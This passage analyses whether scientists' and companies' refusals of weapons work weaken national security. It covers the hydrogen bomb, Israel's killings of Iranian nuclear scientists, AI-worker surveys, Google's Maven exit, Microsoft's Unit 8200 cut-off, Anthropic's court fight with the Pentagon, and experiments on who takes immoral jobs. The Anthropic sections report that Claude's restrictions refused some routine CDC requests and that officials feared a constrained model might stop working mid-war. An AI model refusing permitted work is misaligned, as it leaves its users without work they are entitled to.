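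Los Alamos was able to finish the hydrogen bomb without Teller once he had come up with the key idea. He wanted an earlier test, disliked some of the people chosen to run the work, and left the laboratory in the autumn of 1951. The test went ahead on the laboratory's schedule and succeeded completely. Bethe acknowledged that Teller had contributed more ideas than anyone else, but thought he needed colleagues with better judgment to pick out the good ones. If Teller had left a year earlier, before he had the key idea, the loss might have been much greater.

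A physicist who refused to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 may also not have weakened the United States. The work competed with improvements to atomic bombs that could have doubled the American stockpile, and in September 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers regretted that it was interfering with them. That November, the commission's chairman told Congress that making a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 atomic bombs. Before the new hydrogen bomb design arrived, someone who refused to work on the hydrogen bomb but accepted work on atomic bombs may have done more for American strength than a hydrogen bomb enthusiast did.

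People who leave weapons work can later increase the supply of weapons scientists. In 1946 most of the senior staff of Los Alamos went back to universities, usually to teach and do open research, not in protest. Before the war the largest graduate programmes in physics had about 50 students, and after it some had more than 200. Bethe credits this training with allowing Los Alamos and similar laboratories to recruit large staffs from 1948 onwards. A refuser who becomes a teacher may therefore be a smaller loss to the programme than one who gives up physics, although it takes years for students to make up for the absence.

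### The killing of Iranian scientists

A weapons programme may depend on particular people because designers cannot write down everything they know. Philosophers call this *tacit knowledge*, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. According to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that such knowledge is so central to nuclear weapons that people could in effect uninvent them. If one generation of designers failed to pass on its experience, the next would have to rediscover much of it, even with the blueprints.

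In June 2025, during a twelve-day war, Israel killed many of Iran's senior nuclear scientists, most of them in their homes on the first night. This was a rough test of how much a weapons programme depends on particular people. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* identifies 19 people who died, though it found little information about eight of them, and at least one of those eight may not have been a target. The other eleven are on a list published by the Israeli military. Nine of them had worked on Iran's nuclear weapons project of the early 2000s. Six were experts in explosives or in setting them off at many points at once, and four in the devices that release neutrons to start a chain reaction. Their average age was 60.

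The Institute for Science and International Security judged that Israel's earlier killings of six Iranian nuclear scientists were disruptive in the short term but manageable. It expected the 2025 killings to do more lasting damage because Israel also destroyed many of the programme's facilities and a copy of its archive, and threatened to kill anyone who took up the work. Full knowledge of the most sensitive projects may have existed only in a few people's heads.

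Estimates of the delay differ widely. Israel's ambassador to France told the Associated Press that the killings had set the programme back by "quite a number of years", the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. An Israeli military spokesman said of the dead scientists that "there is no one to replace them" (JNS's *Israel believes Iranian nuclear program was set back by years*). An Iranian official boasted that hundreds of scientists could take their places, but the president of the university that lost five of them conceded that closing the gap would take time. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also concludes that Iran could, over time, replace the people it lost.

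Estimates by American intelligence agencies imply a shorter delay, of three to nine months. Before the attacks of June 2025, the agencies thought Iran could produce enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in three to six months. Afterwards they put the time at about nine months to a year, and they had not changed this estimate by May 2026, more than two months into a second war (Middle East Eye (2026), *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear*, drawing on reporting by Reuters). The Pentagon had earlier estimated a delay of up to two years. Also in May 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security again described a major setback and thought the deaths of key personnel had contributed to it (Vilches Arguello (2026), *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*).

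Nobody can separate the effect of the killings from that of the bombing. The United States and Israel struck uranium plants, laboratories and records within the same two weeks, and the American estimate covers the whole programme, including the time Iran would need to enrich uranium. Losing the scientists may matter more for building a warhead small enough to fit on a missile than for building a crude device. Israeli officials also had reason to exaggerate the damage, and Iranian officials to deny it.

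Even so, Israel's attacks on Iranian scientists suggest a rough upper limit on the effect of a similar number of resignations. Scientists who resign leave their notes behind, can answer a former colleague's questions, and can come back, as Bethe did. Ten of the eleven Iranians on the Israeli list also held university posts, so they had probably trained some of their own successors. Fear presumably discourages new recruits more than an older colleague's disapproval does. On the other hand, the attacks gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb, which a scientist's refusal would not do.

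Losing particular people can do more damage to a small programme, or to one that has shared its work with only a few people. A programme also has to keep working to retain its knowledge. If its designers stop for a whole generation, that knowledge may disappear even if nobody is killed or refuses to work.

### How many would refuse

Today's AI researchers have more employers to choose from than physicists had in 1950, and more of them have been asked about military work. In spring 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, emailed a survey to about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that 38% of respondents felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40% were neutral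 and under a quarter felt negative.

Only 160 people replied, a response rate of 4%, and 140 of them answered this question, so the 38% represents about 53 people. The respondents resembled the wider group in employer size, location and type of work, but Aiken and colleagues warn that the people who replied may hold different views from those who did not. They call the results a first step and not definitive. A later summary by CSET gives 164 replies and a response rate of 1.4%, which would mean that the invitation went to nearly 12,000 people.

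Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield or office ones, and concern about causing harm was among the most common reasons for declining. People whose employers had done Pentagon-funded research were more positive than others. Familiarity may have reassured them, or people with objections may have avoided such employers.

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American military, surveyed software engineers in 2021 and received 1,178 replies, a response rate of 1.1%. According to CSET, most of the engineers were comfortable with many military uses of AI, such as auditing payments and managing supplies, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force without supervision. An engineer who is uncomfortable with a weapon may still work on it. CSET says its own survey comes closer to measuring behaviour because it concerned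 people's own work, but the main question still asked how they felt.

A survey in autumn 2019 asked people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences how they would respond if their own organisation took up a kind of work they opposed. Of all 524 respondents, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign over it (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

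It is easy to threaten to leave in a questionnaire. When Google took on Project Maven, under 5% of its employees signed the petition, and Aiken and colleagues report that several resigned. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and most Google employees were not AI researchers, so the petition figure is not directly comparable with the 31% from the survey. But the gap is large enough to suggest that far fewer than 31% would actually leave. All of these surveys are also at least five years old, so they don't cover the 2026 arguments over "any lawful use" terms.

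Even if 31% did refuse, the effect would depend on how many people could do the job. If a country has 100,000 AI engineers and its armed forces need 5,000, the refusals still leave 69,000 people available and barely affect recruitment. If a project needs ten specialists and the country has only ten, on average three will refuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten accept is 0.69 to the power of ten, or about 2%, so the project will almost certainly be short of people.

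Surveys are least informative about the specialists a programme would find hardest to replace. People who answered the 2019 survey had lower h-indexes, a score that combines how much researchers publish with how often others cite them, than those who ignored it, so the most prominent researchers were the least likely to have given their views.

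## What happened when AI companies and their staff drew limits

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each refused some military or intelligence work since 2018. Nobody can observe what would have happened if they had kept doing the work, so any estimate of the delay or cost has to come from dates, contract values and court records. The companies also supplied different things, some much easier to replace than others.

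### Google and Project Maven

Google was a subcontractor on Project Maven, and from 2017 its engineers helped build software that picked out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. After the news site Gizmodo revealed the work in March 2018, employees signed a petition against it and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019, which gave the Pentagon nine months' notice.

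A week later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. Under them, Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, but it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. In October 2018 it also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the necessary certifications.

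Other companies were already working on Maven or soon joined. Clarifai, a New York start-up, worked on image recognition for the project at the same time as Google. Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir had taken over from Google, and Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had won about $50 million of Maven work after Google left. General Holmes had feared a wider withdrawal, but these firms were willing to do the work.

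If Palantir was in place by December 2019, Maven went without a company in Google's role for nine months at most. The real gap was probably shorter, because other contractors kept working and the military had been using early Maven software since late 2017. These dates don't show whether the software's quality suffered. Google employed some of the world's best image recognition specialists, so the software may have been worse for a year or two than it would have been with their help.

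Signs of long-term damage are hard to find. Palantir's Maven Smart System labels objects in video and also combines drone footage, satellite images and other intelligence on one screen, where officers can choose targets and assign weapons to them. Emelia Probasco of CSET studied one of its main early users, the army's 18th Airborne Corps. Her *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reported that about 20 people using the system could match a targeting team of some 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and over 100,000 by autumn 2026.

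Losing Google also does not seem to have cost the Pentagon much extra. Google executives expected Maven to grow from about $15 million to $250 million a year, according to emails leaked in 2018. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth $480 million, and in 2025 it raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion, or about $255 million a year. The comparison is loose because the two sums are for different software at different dates.

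Google gradually returned to military work. In December 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it deleted the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, head of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In 2026 Google signed a contract to supply AI for classified military work. Three of its AI researchers, Alex Turner, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned over its military work.

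The 2018 petitioners asked for a policy that Google would never build warfare technology, and they got one that lasted less than seven years. During that time, the refusal kept Google's engineers off weapons projects. It delayed Maven by months at most, and it probably cost Google more in lost business than it cost the Pentagon. Maven grew far beyond what the petitioners objected to, so it isn't an example of refusal leading to restraint, nor is it an example of refusal causing serious harm.

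### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's staff had less success at first. In their February 2019 letter, they demanded a say in how their work was used. The letter concerned a $479 million contract to supply the army with headsets that project information onto a soldier's view. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that people had elected to protect their freedoms. The army later expanded the programme to as much as $21.9 billion. Microsoft handed it to Anduril, a weapons company, in 2025 after years of technical trouble. Nothing suggests that the letter delayed the headsets.

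In September 2025, Microsoft switched off some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spying agency. *'A million calls an hour'* (2025), by Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham in the Guardian, had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud service to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the recordings had helped to choose bombing targets in Gaza. Employees and former employees had been protesting against Microsoft's Israeli military contracts for more than a year, and in August a group of them occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of the protesters. When Smith announced the decision to cut off the services a month later, he said a review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report.

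It is impossible to tell how much the protests contributed to Microsoft's refusal. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which exposed a breach of the ban on mass surveillance of civilians in Microsoft's terms of service. The refusal was also narrow, since Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including those for cybersecurity.

Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit seven weeks after the Guardian's story, which seems to have given the unit enough time to move its data. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its recordings out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands within days of the story and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not confirm this. An Israeli security official said the cut-off had not damaged the military's capabilities, but the official had reason to say so whether or not it was true.

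Storage is among the easiest services to replace, because a recording is the same file on any company's computers. The AI services may have been harder to move, since software that searches and transcribes calls on one cloud usually needs some rewriting before it runs on another. But weeks of work for a few programmers is a small obstacle for a national intelligence agency. The refusal therefore raised Israel's risk only slightly if the phone recordings helped it prevent attacks, and did little to prevent the misuse of force if they led to it. Microsoft did stop taking part, and showed other customers that it would sometimes enforce its terms of service against a government.

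### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic wanted the military as a customer. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the history, most of it undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. Anthropic's rules for these customers were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms and, after 18 months of vetting, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance.

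In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording.

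Amodei's objections were partly technical. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, an agency can legally buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and AI could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

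Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, telling the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". This matters for national security because a technical objection ends once the model is reliable enough, but a moral one may last as long as the company does.

On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats were at odds, because the label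 would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act would imply that the military needed it.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In the first week of March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude from their systems within 180 days.

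### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms that constrained the military beyond what the law required, and had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also wrote that the company had used the negotiations for publicity and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

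Lin found little support for that last fear. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The government did not dispute this, and by the summer its lawyers had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic had a back door. Anthropic's ban on the two uses was therefore a contract term that the company had no technical means to enforce, and it might never find out if a commander broke it.

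The claim about an approval role is harder to judge. Michael later explained that it referred to a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him there that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If a commander had minutes to respond to a missile attack and believed he needed that permission, the delay could be deadly. But a supplier that offers exceptions is less rigid than one that offers none, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

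The two sides also disagreed about the significance of an Anthropic executive's question to a military software supplier about Claude's part in an operation. Michael took it as a sign that Anthropic might interfere in a war. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, took the Pentagon's worry more seriously in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds some restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one such case, which Lin had looked at, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency,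 and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests every new version before using it, which should catch refusals on routine tasks but might miss one in a rare situation that nobody thought to test.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a vital AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. For example, if a warship faced a hundred small drones at once and its crew let software choose the order in which to shoot them down, Anthropic might call that lethal autonomous warfare or ordinary air defence, and the navy would want to know which in advance. The appeals court mentioned an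 actual dispute of this kind, over whether Anthropic's terms covered an operation already under way abroad.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits on those uses would have constrained the military little in practice. The remaining disagreement was over who had the authority to set limits. Anthropic could ask why the Pentagon would not put its public statement in a contract. The Pentagon could answer that no commander could keep track if thousands of suppliers each wrote their own rules of war, and that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

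### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice. A 2010 law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. That difference in wording helps explain why Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

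Lin, who heard the case about the 2010 law, blocked the measures against Anthropic in March and ruled for the company on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished it for criticising the Pentagon in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also struck down the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Much of her reasoning concerned government behaviour that did not fit the alleged danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". In April the government was discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, the company's new and more powerful model. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

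The D.C. Circuit, which heard the case about the 2018 law, had declined in April to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI models "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

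Katsas, joined by Rao, held that a supply chain risk under the 2018 law does not require bad intentions. The majority read the law's word "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something. It considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. The majority also rejected the free speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI. It accepted the Pentagon's fear that a model with too many constraints might shut down without warning. Katsas called this a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

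Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop people who subvert American systems by deception, as Russian and Chinese suppliers were accused of doing. On the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) had similarly argued that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's contract quietly instead of arguing in public about its terms.

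Neither ruling shows whether Anthropic's refusal made the United States less safe. Katsas and Rao deferred to the Pentagon on national security, so their decision means that its fear was reasonable enough to meet the law's standard. It does not establish that Claude would have failed in a war. Lin found that Hegseth wanted to make an example of Anthropic, but that does not prove that every worry about the company's limits was unfounded. Both courts assumed that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic at any time, and Anthropic agreed.

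The September ruling left the designation under the 2018 law in force, so military contractors still cannot use Claude on defence contracts. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

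### How hard Claude was to replace

Before Anthropic and the Pentagon split, Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior Pentagon official as saying that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" and that the Pentagon would punish Anthropic for forcing it to act.

How quickly agencies removed Claude varied with how their staff used it. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week. Their users were mostly office workers who could switch to another chatbot the next day. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days, until the beginning of September. That is the closest thing to an official estimate of how long replacing Claude would take, although it may include a safety margin.

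The military kept using Claude during that time. Duffy's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran within hours of Hegseth's announcement, with the help of Anthropic's tools. Claude was still in heavy use in the war in late March, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The refusal therefore took nothing from the military in the first weeks of the war. Any loss came later, as each office moved to another model.

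Finding other suppliers took much less time than removing Claude. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, to put their AI on classified networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its deal also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". If Altman was right, the Pentagon accepted much the same limits from OpenAI, which makes its quarrel with Anthropic harder to understand. If Amodei was right, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the two uses but did not prevent the Pentagon from using other AI for them.

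A replacement under contract may still be worse than Claude. Axios reported that some officials thought Anthropic was a big reason the United States was probably six to twelve months ahead of China in using AI for defence. The officials were anonymous, and some people on both sides were then trying to revive the deal, so they may have exaggerated. If they were right about the lead, and the models replacing Claude were three months behind it for military purposes, the American lead would shrink to between three and nine months until the replacements caught up. That loss would be larger than any the Pentagon seems to have suffered when Google left Maven.

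The government also limited its own loss by continuing to work with Anthropic. After the company announced Mythos on 7 April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it, according to press reports. Lin's injunction had by then returned other agencies to their position before the ban, but the designation under the 2018 law still applied to the Pentagon. Anthropic was offering Mythos mainly to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and officials evidently preferred using a supplier they had called a risk to doing that work without Mythos.

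Anthropic bore the most visible costs. The Pentagon cancelled its agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic forecast that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the ban. Anthropic made the forecast while trying to persuade a judge, and Lin's injunction soon removed the most sweeping measures. Reuters still reported in September that Anthropic put its losses in the billions.

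Other companies were harmed too. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts, frozen partnerships and been forced to rebuild products that contained Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Most of this harm came from the government's response to Anthropic's refusal, not from the refusal itself. Hegseth could have ended the contract by ordinary means, as the brief pointed out, and accepted Amodei's offer to help with the transition. The Pentagon would still have had to replace Claude on its classified systems, which would have taken months and perhaps left it with a weaker model for a while. The refusal itself would have caused the military only that smaller loss. The harm to contractors and civilian agencies came from the decision to punish the company, and the government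 could have avoided it even if every one of the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic's limits had been justified.

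## Whether the people who stay are less careful

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which a refuser's replacement would probably be worse. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job, and his family is suffering. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man says the research will continue either way, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the work along faster. The older man admits that this rival's zeal alarms him and is one reason he wants George.

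Williams was criticizing utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. A utilitarian would tell George to accept the job, because his family would benefit and the weapons would advance more slowly. In the story, refusing does speed up the development of chemical weapons. But Williams invented the story, so it is not evidence that the people who replace those who refuse are usually zealots.

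The rival might also be zealous without being careless. A zealous, meticulous chemist would give the country nerve gas sooner, which people who think the gas deters attack would welcome, while a sloppy chemist would cause leaks that nobody wants. Critics of refusal who talk about careful people can mean technical care, which keeps a guidance computer from failing, or moral care, concern about whom the weapon will hurt. In his *Nature* article, Allen wanted talented researchers to help with both kinds of risk.

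According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes, Williams also objected that utilitarianism holds people responsible for too much, including what others do, so that George becomes answerable for his rival's work. He put even more weight on the objection that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity. George lives by his opposition to chemical weapons, yet utilitarianism requires him to drop it as soon as another man's plans mean that refusing would lead to a worse overall outcome. If Williams is right, George is justified in refusing even though the weapons arrive sooner. A critic can accept this and still argue that the refusal raised the risk.

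### Who takes work that others think immoral

Whether real replacements have fewer scruples is a question about labour markets. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, began with a model in which a worker accepts a job if

w − c − θI ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c the cost of effort, I how immoral people generally think the job is, θ how much this worker minds doing immoral work, and u what the worker gets by staying out. Suppose two engineers would each take an ordinary job for $50 an hour, and I is 1 for a job making poison gas. If θ is 5 for the first engineer and 25 for the second, they will want $55 and $75 to make the gas. An employer that can fill its posts at $60 hires only the first. The model therefore predicts that immoral work pays more and that the people who do it have fewer scruples.

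To check the prediction about pay, the three economists asked 177 students in Zurich to rate how immoral 20 industries were, among them weapons, tobacco, betting and lending. They compared the ratings with wages in the Swiss Labor Force Survey for 2010 to 2016, adjusting for differences such as workers' age, experience and managerial duties. Industries that students rated one standard deviation more immoral paid about 15% more an hour. Because the economists had picked the industries themselves, they asked assistants who did not know the research question to pick 50. The premium was 7% when students rated this set and 9% when 303 people from a broadly representative Swiss sample did. These are correlations, so weapons makers and lenders may pay more because they need rarer skills.

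In the laboratory, Schneider and colleagues could vary the morality of a job while holding everything else fixed. Their first experiment, in 2017, had 240 participants and began with a test of honesty. Each participant reported a die roll that nobody else could see and earned more for a higher number, but a false report could cost a charity the money to treat a child for malaria. The economists classed the 66 people who lied only in their own favour as having low concern for morality.

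Participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for paid work advising a client who had to choose among ten options. Each of nine options gave the client a franc and paid for a child's malaria treatment, while the tenth gave the client nothing and took a treatment away. In some groups the job was to recommend a good option, and in others it was to recommend the bad one and claim it would save the most children.

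People with low concern offered to do the dishonest job in 90.6% of cases, and the others in 61.6%. More than a fifth of the others never offered to do it. Dishonest work paid about 2.60 francs more per job, and this pay gap did not shrink over the rounds. When the job was honest, almost everyone applied and the two types behaved alike.

In that experiment refusing did some good, because employers who could not find enough workers left jobs undone. In the second experiment, in autumn 2023, the economists prevented this by having computer players take any of the four jobs in each round that the 354 participants turned down. The job was to tell Americans, falsely, that guns are an uncommon cause of death among minors, and to move donations from Everytown for Gun Safety to the National Rifle Association. Few participants considered the job ethical. A worker could move 0.60 francs per job, or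 give up 0.20 francs of pay to move only 0.40. The computers always moved the full amount.

On a utilitarian view, someone in this position should take the job and limit the harm, as George should. But people with high moral concern made only 79.4% of the offers they could have made, against 96.8% for people with low concern, who were 21.5 percentage points more likely to get the work. One participant gave up substantial earnings and left the session, knowing that this would not change the final donations. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people mainly want to avoid taking part in immoral work, whatever effect their absence has. In weapons work, this means scrupulous people may stay away even when their presence would help, and leave the job to someone less scrupulous.

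Other groups did a moral version of the same work. They spread the true statement and moved money towards Everytown, and could give up 0.20 francs to move more of it. The economists expected these workers to be more generous than those in the immoral job, which had attracted less scrupulous people. Instead, workers in the moral job paid for the better outcome about 17% of the time, and workers in the immoral job about 34%. The immoral job's higher wage may have made generosity easier to afford, since adjusting for pay cut the gap to about ten points, which could be due to chance. Some workers may also have wanted to make up for a job they disliked, while those doing good work may have felt free to keep their money. The economists offer these explanations cautiously because they thought of them after seeing the result.

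Concern still affected what people did within the jobs. Across both versions, people with high concern paid for the better outcome in 40% of cases and people with low concern in 16%. Moving the full amount shifts the balance between the two charities by 1.20 francs, and moving the smaller amount by 0.80. If these shares applied to the immoral job, a worker with high concern would do 1.20 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 1.04 francs of damage on average, and one with low concern 1.20 − 0.16 × 0.40 = 1.14. So if a worker with high concern refused the job and one with low concern took it, the damage would rise by about 9%.

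A few days before the 2017 experiment, the economists asked 237 people to rate their willingness to work for 26 well-known companies and in 20 industries. The participants had not yet read anything about morality. Those whom the die game later classed as having low concern were more willing than the others to work in places that other people considered immoral. The survey measured intentions, not actual careers, although people who often got the dishonest job in the laboratory also tended to be more willing to work in such places. The plan for the 2023 experiment was public before it began, whereas the entry for the 2017 experiment, cited in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* as Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020), dates from three years after the sessions. The later experiment is therefore better protected against choosing the analysis to suit the results.

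### From the laboratory to a weapons plant

The die game measures whether someone will lie for a few francs at a charity's expense. Their behavior in the game could predict whether an engineer will sign off a test that nobody ran, but it is a poor guide to how often the same engineer makes an honest mistake in a wiring diagram. The experiments are therefore mainly about moral care and give no direct evidence that replacements build less reliable weapons.

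The sorting also depends on workers seeing the job as immoral. In the model, scruples have no effect on who applies if I is zero. An engineer who believes that defending the country is a duty may have stronger moral convictions than a colleague who refuses, and may turn down better pay elsewhere to build missiles. More of the AI workers in CSET's survey felt positive than negative about Pentagon projects, so there may be hardly any sorting for logistics software. Sorting should be strongest for poison gas and for weapons that select and kill targets by themselves, which machine-learning researchers opposed most. In those cases, conscientious refusal is most likely to leave the work to people who care less about its victims.

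The computer in Zurich hired whoever asked for the lowest wage. American defence employers often need staff with a security clearance, for which investigators check applicants' debts, criminal records and honesty. This screening should remove some of the people who would lie for money. It doesn't favour people who have doubts about the weapon, and an applicant who voiced such doubts in an interview might not get the job.

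### Leaving and speaking up

Careful people can also leave an organisation they already work for. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, those who care most about quality leave first, and they would also have complained loudest. He had seen this with the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, leaving the railways with those who put up with poor service.

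Suppose a drone project has a hundred staff, including ten engineers who would object if a manager skipped a safety test. If six of those ten resign over a new contract, the project loses 6% of its staff but 60% of the people who would object. The remaining four may also find it harder to speak up, because objecting is easier in a larger group. But Hirschman thought that managers listen more to people who might leave, so the four may gain influence if the resignations make managers afraid of losing them too.

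*How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes what happened to doubters who stayed in government as the United States entered the Vietnam War. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, wrote that the government domesticated its dissenters. When Undersecretary of State George Ball began to express doubts, colleagues made him the official devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, felt that they had heard the case for peace, and went on escalating. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

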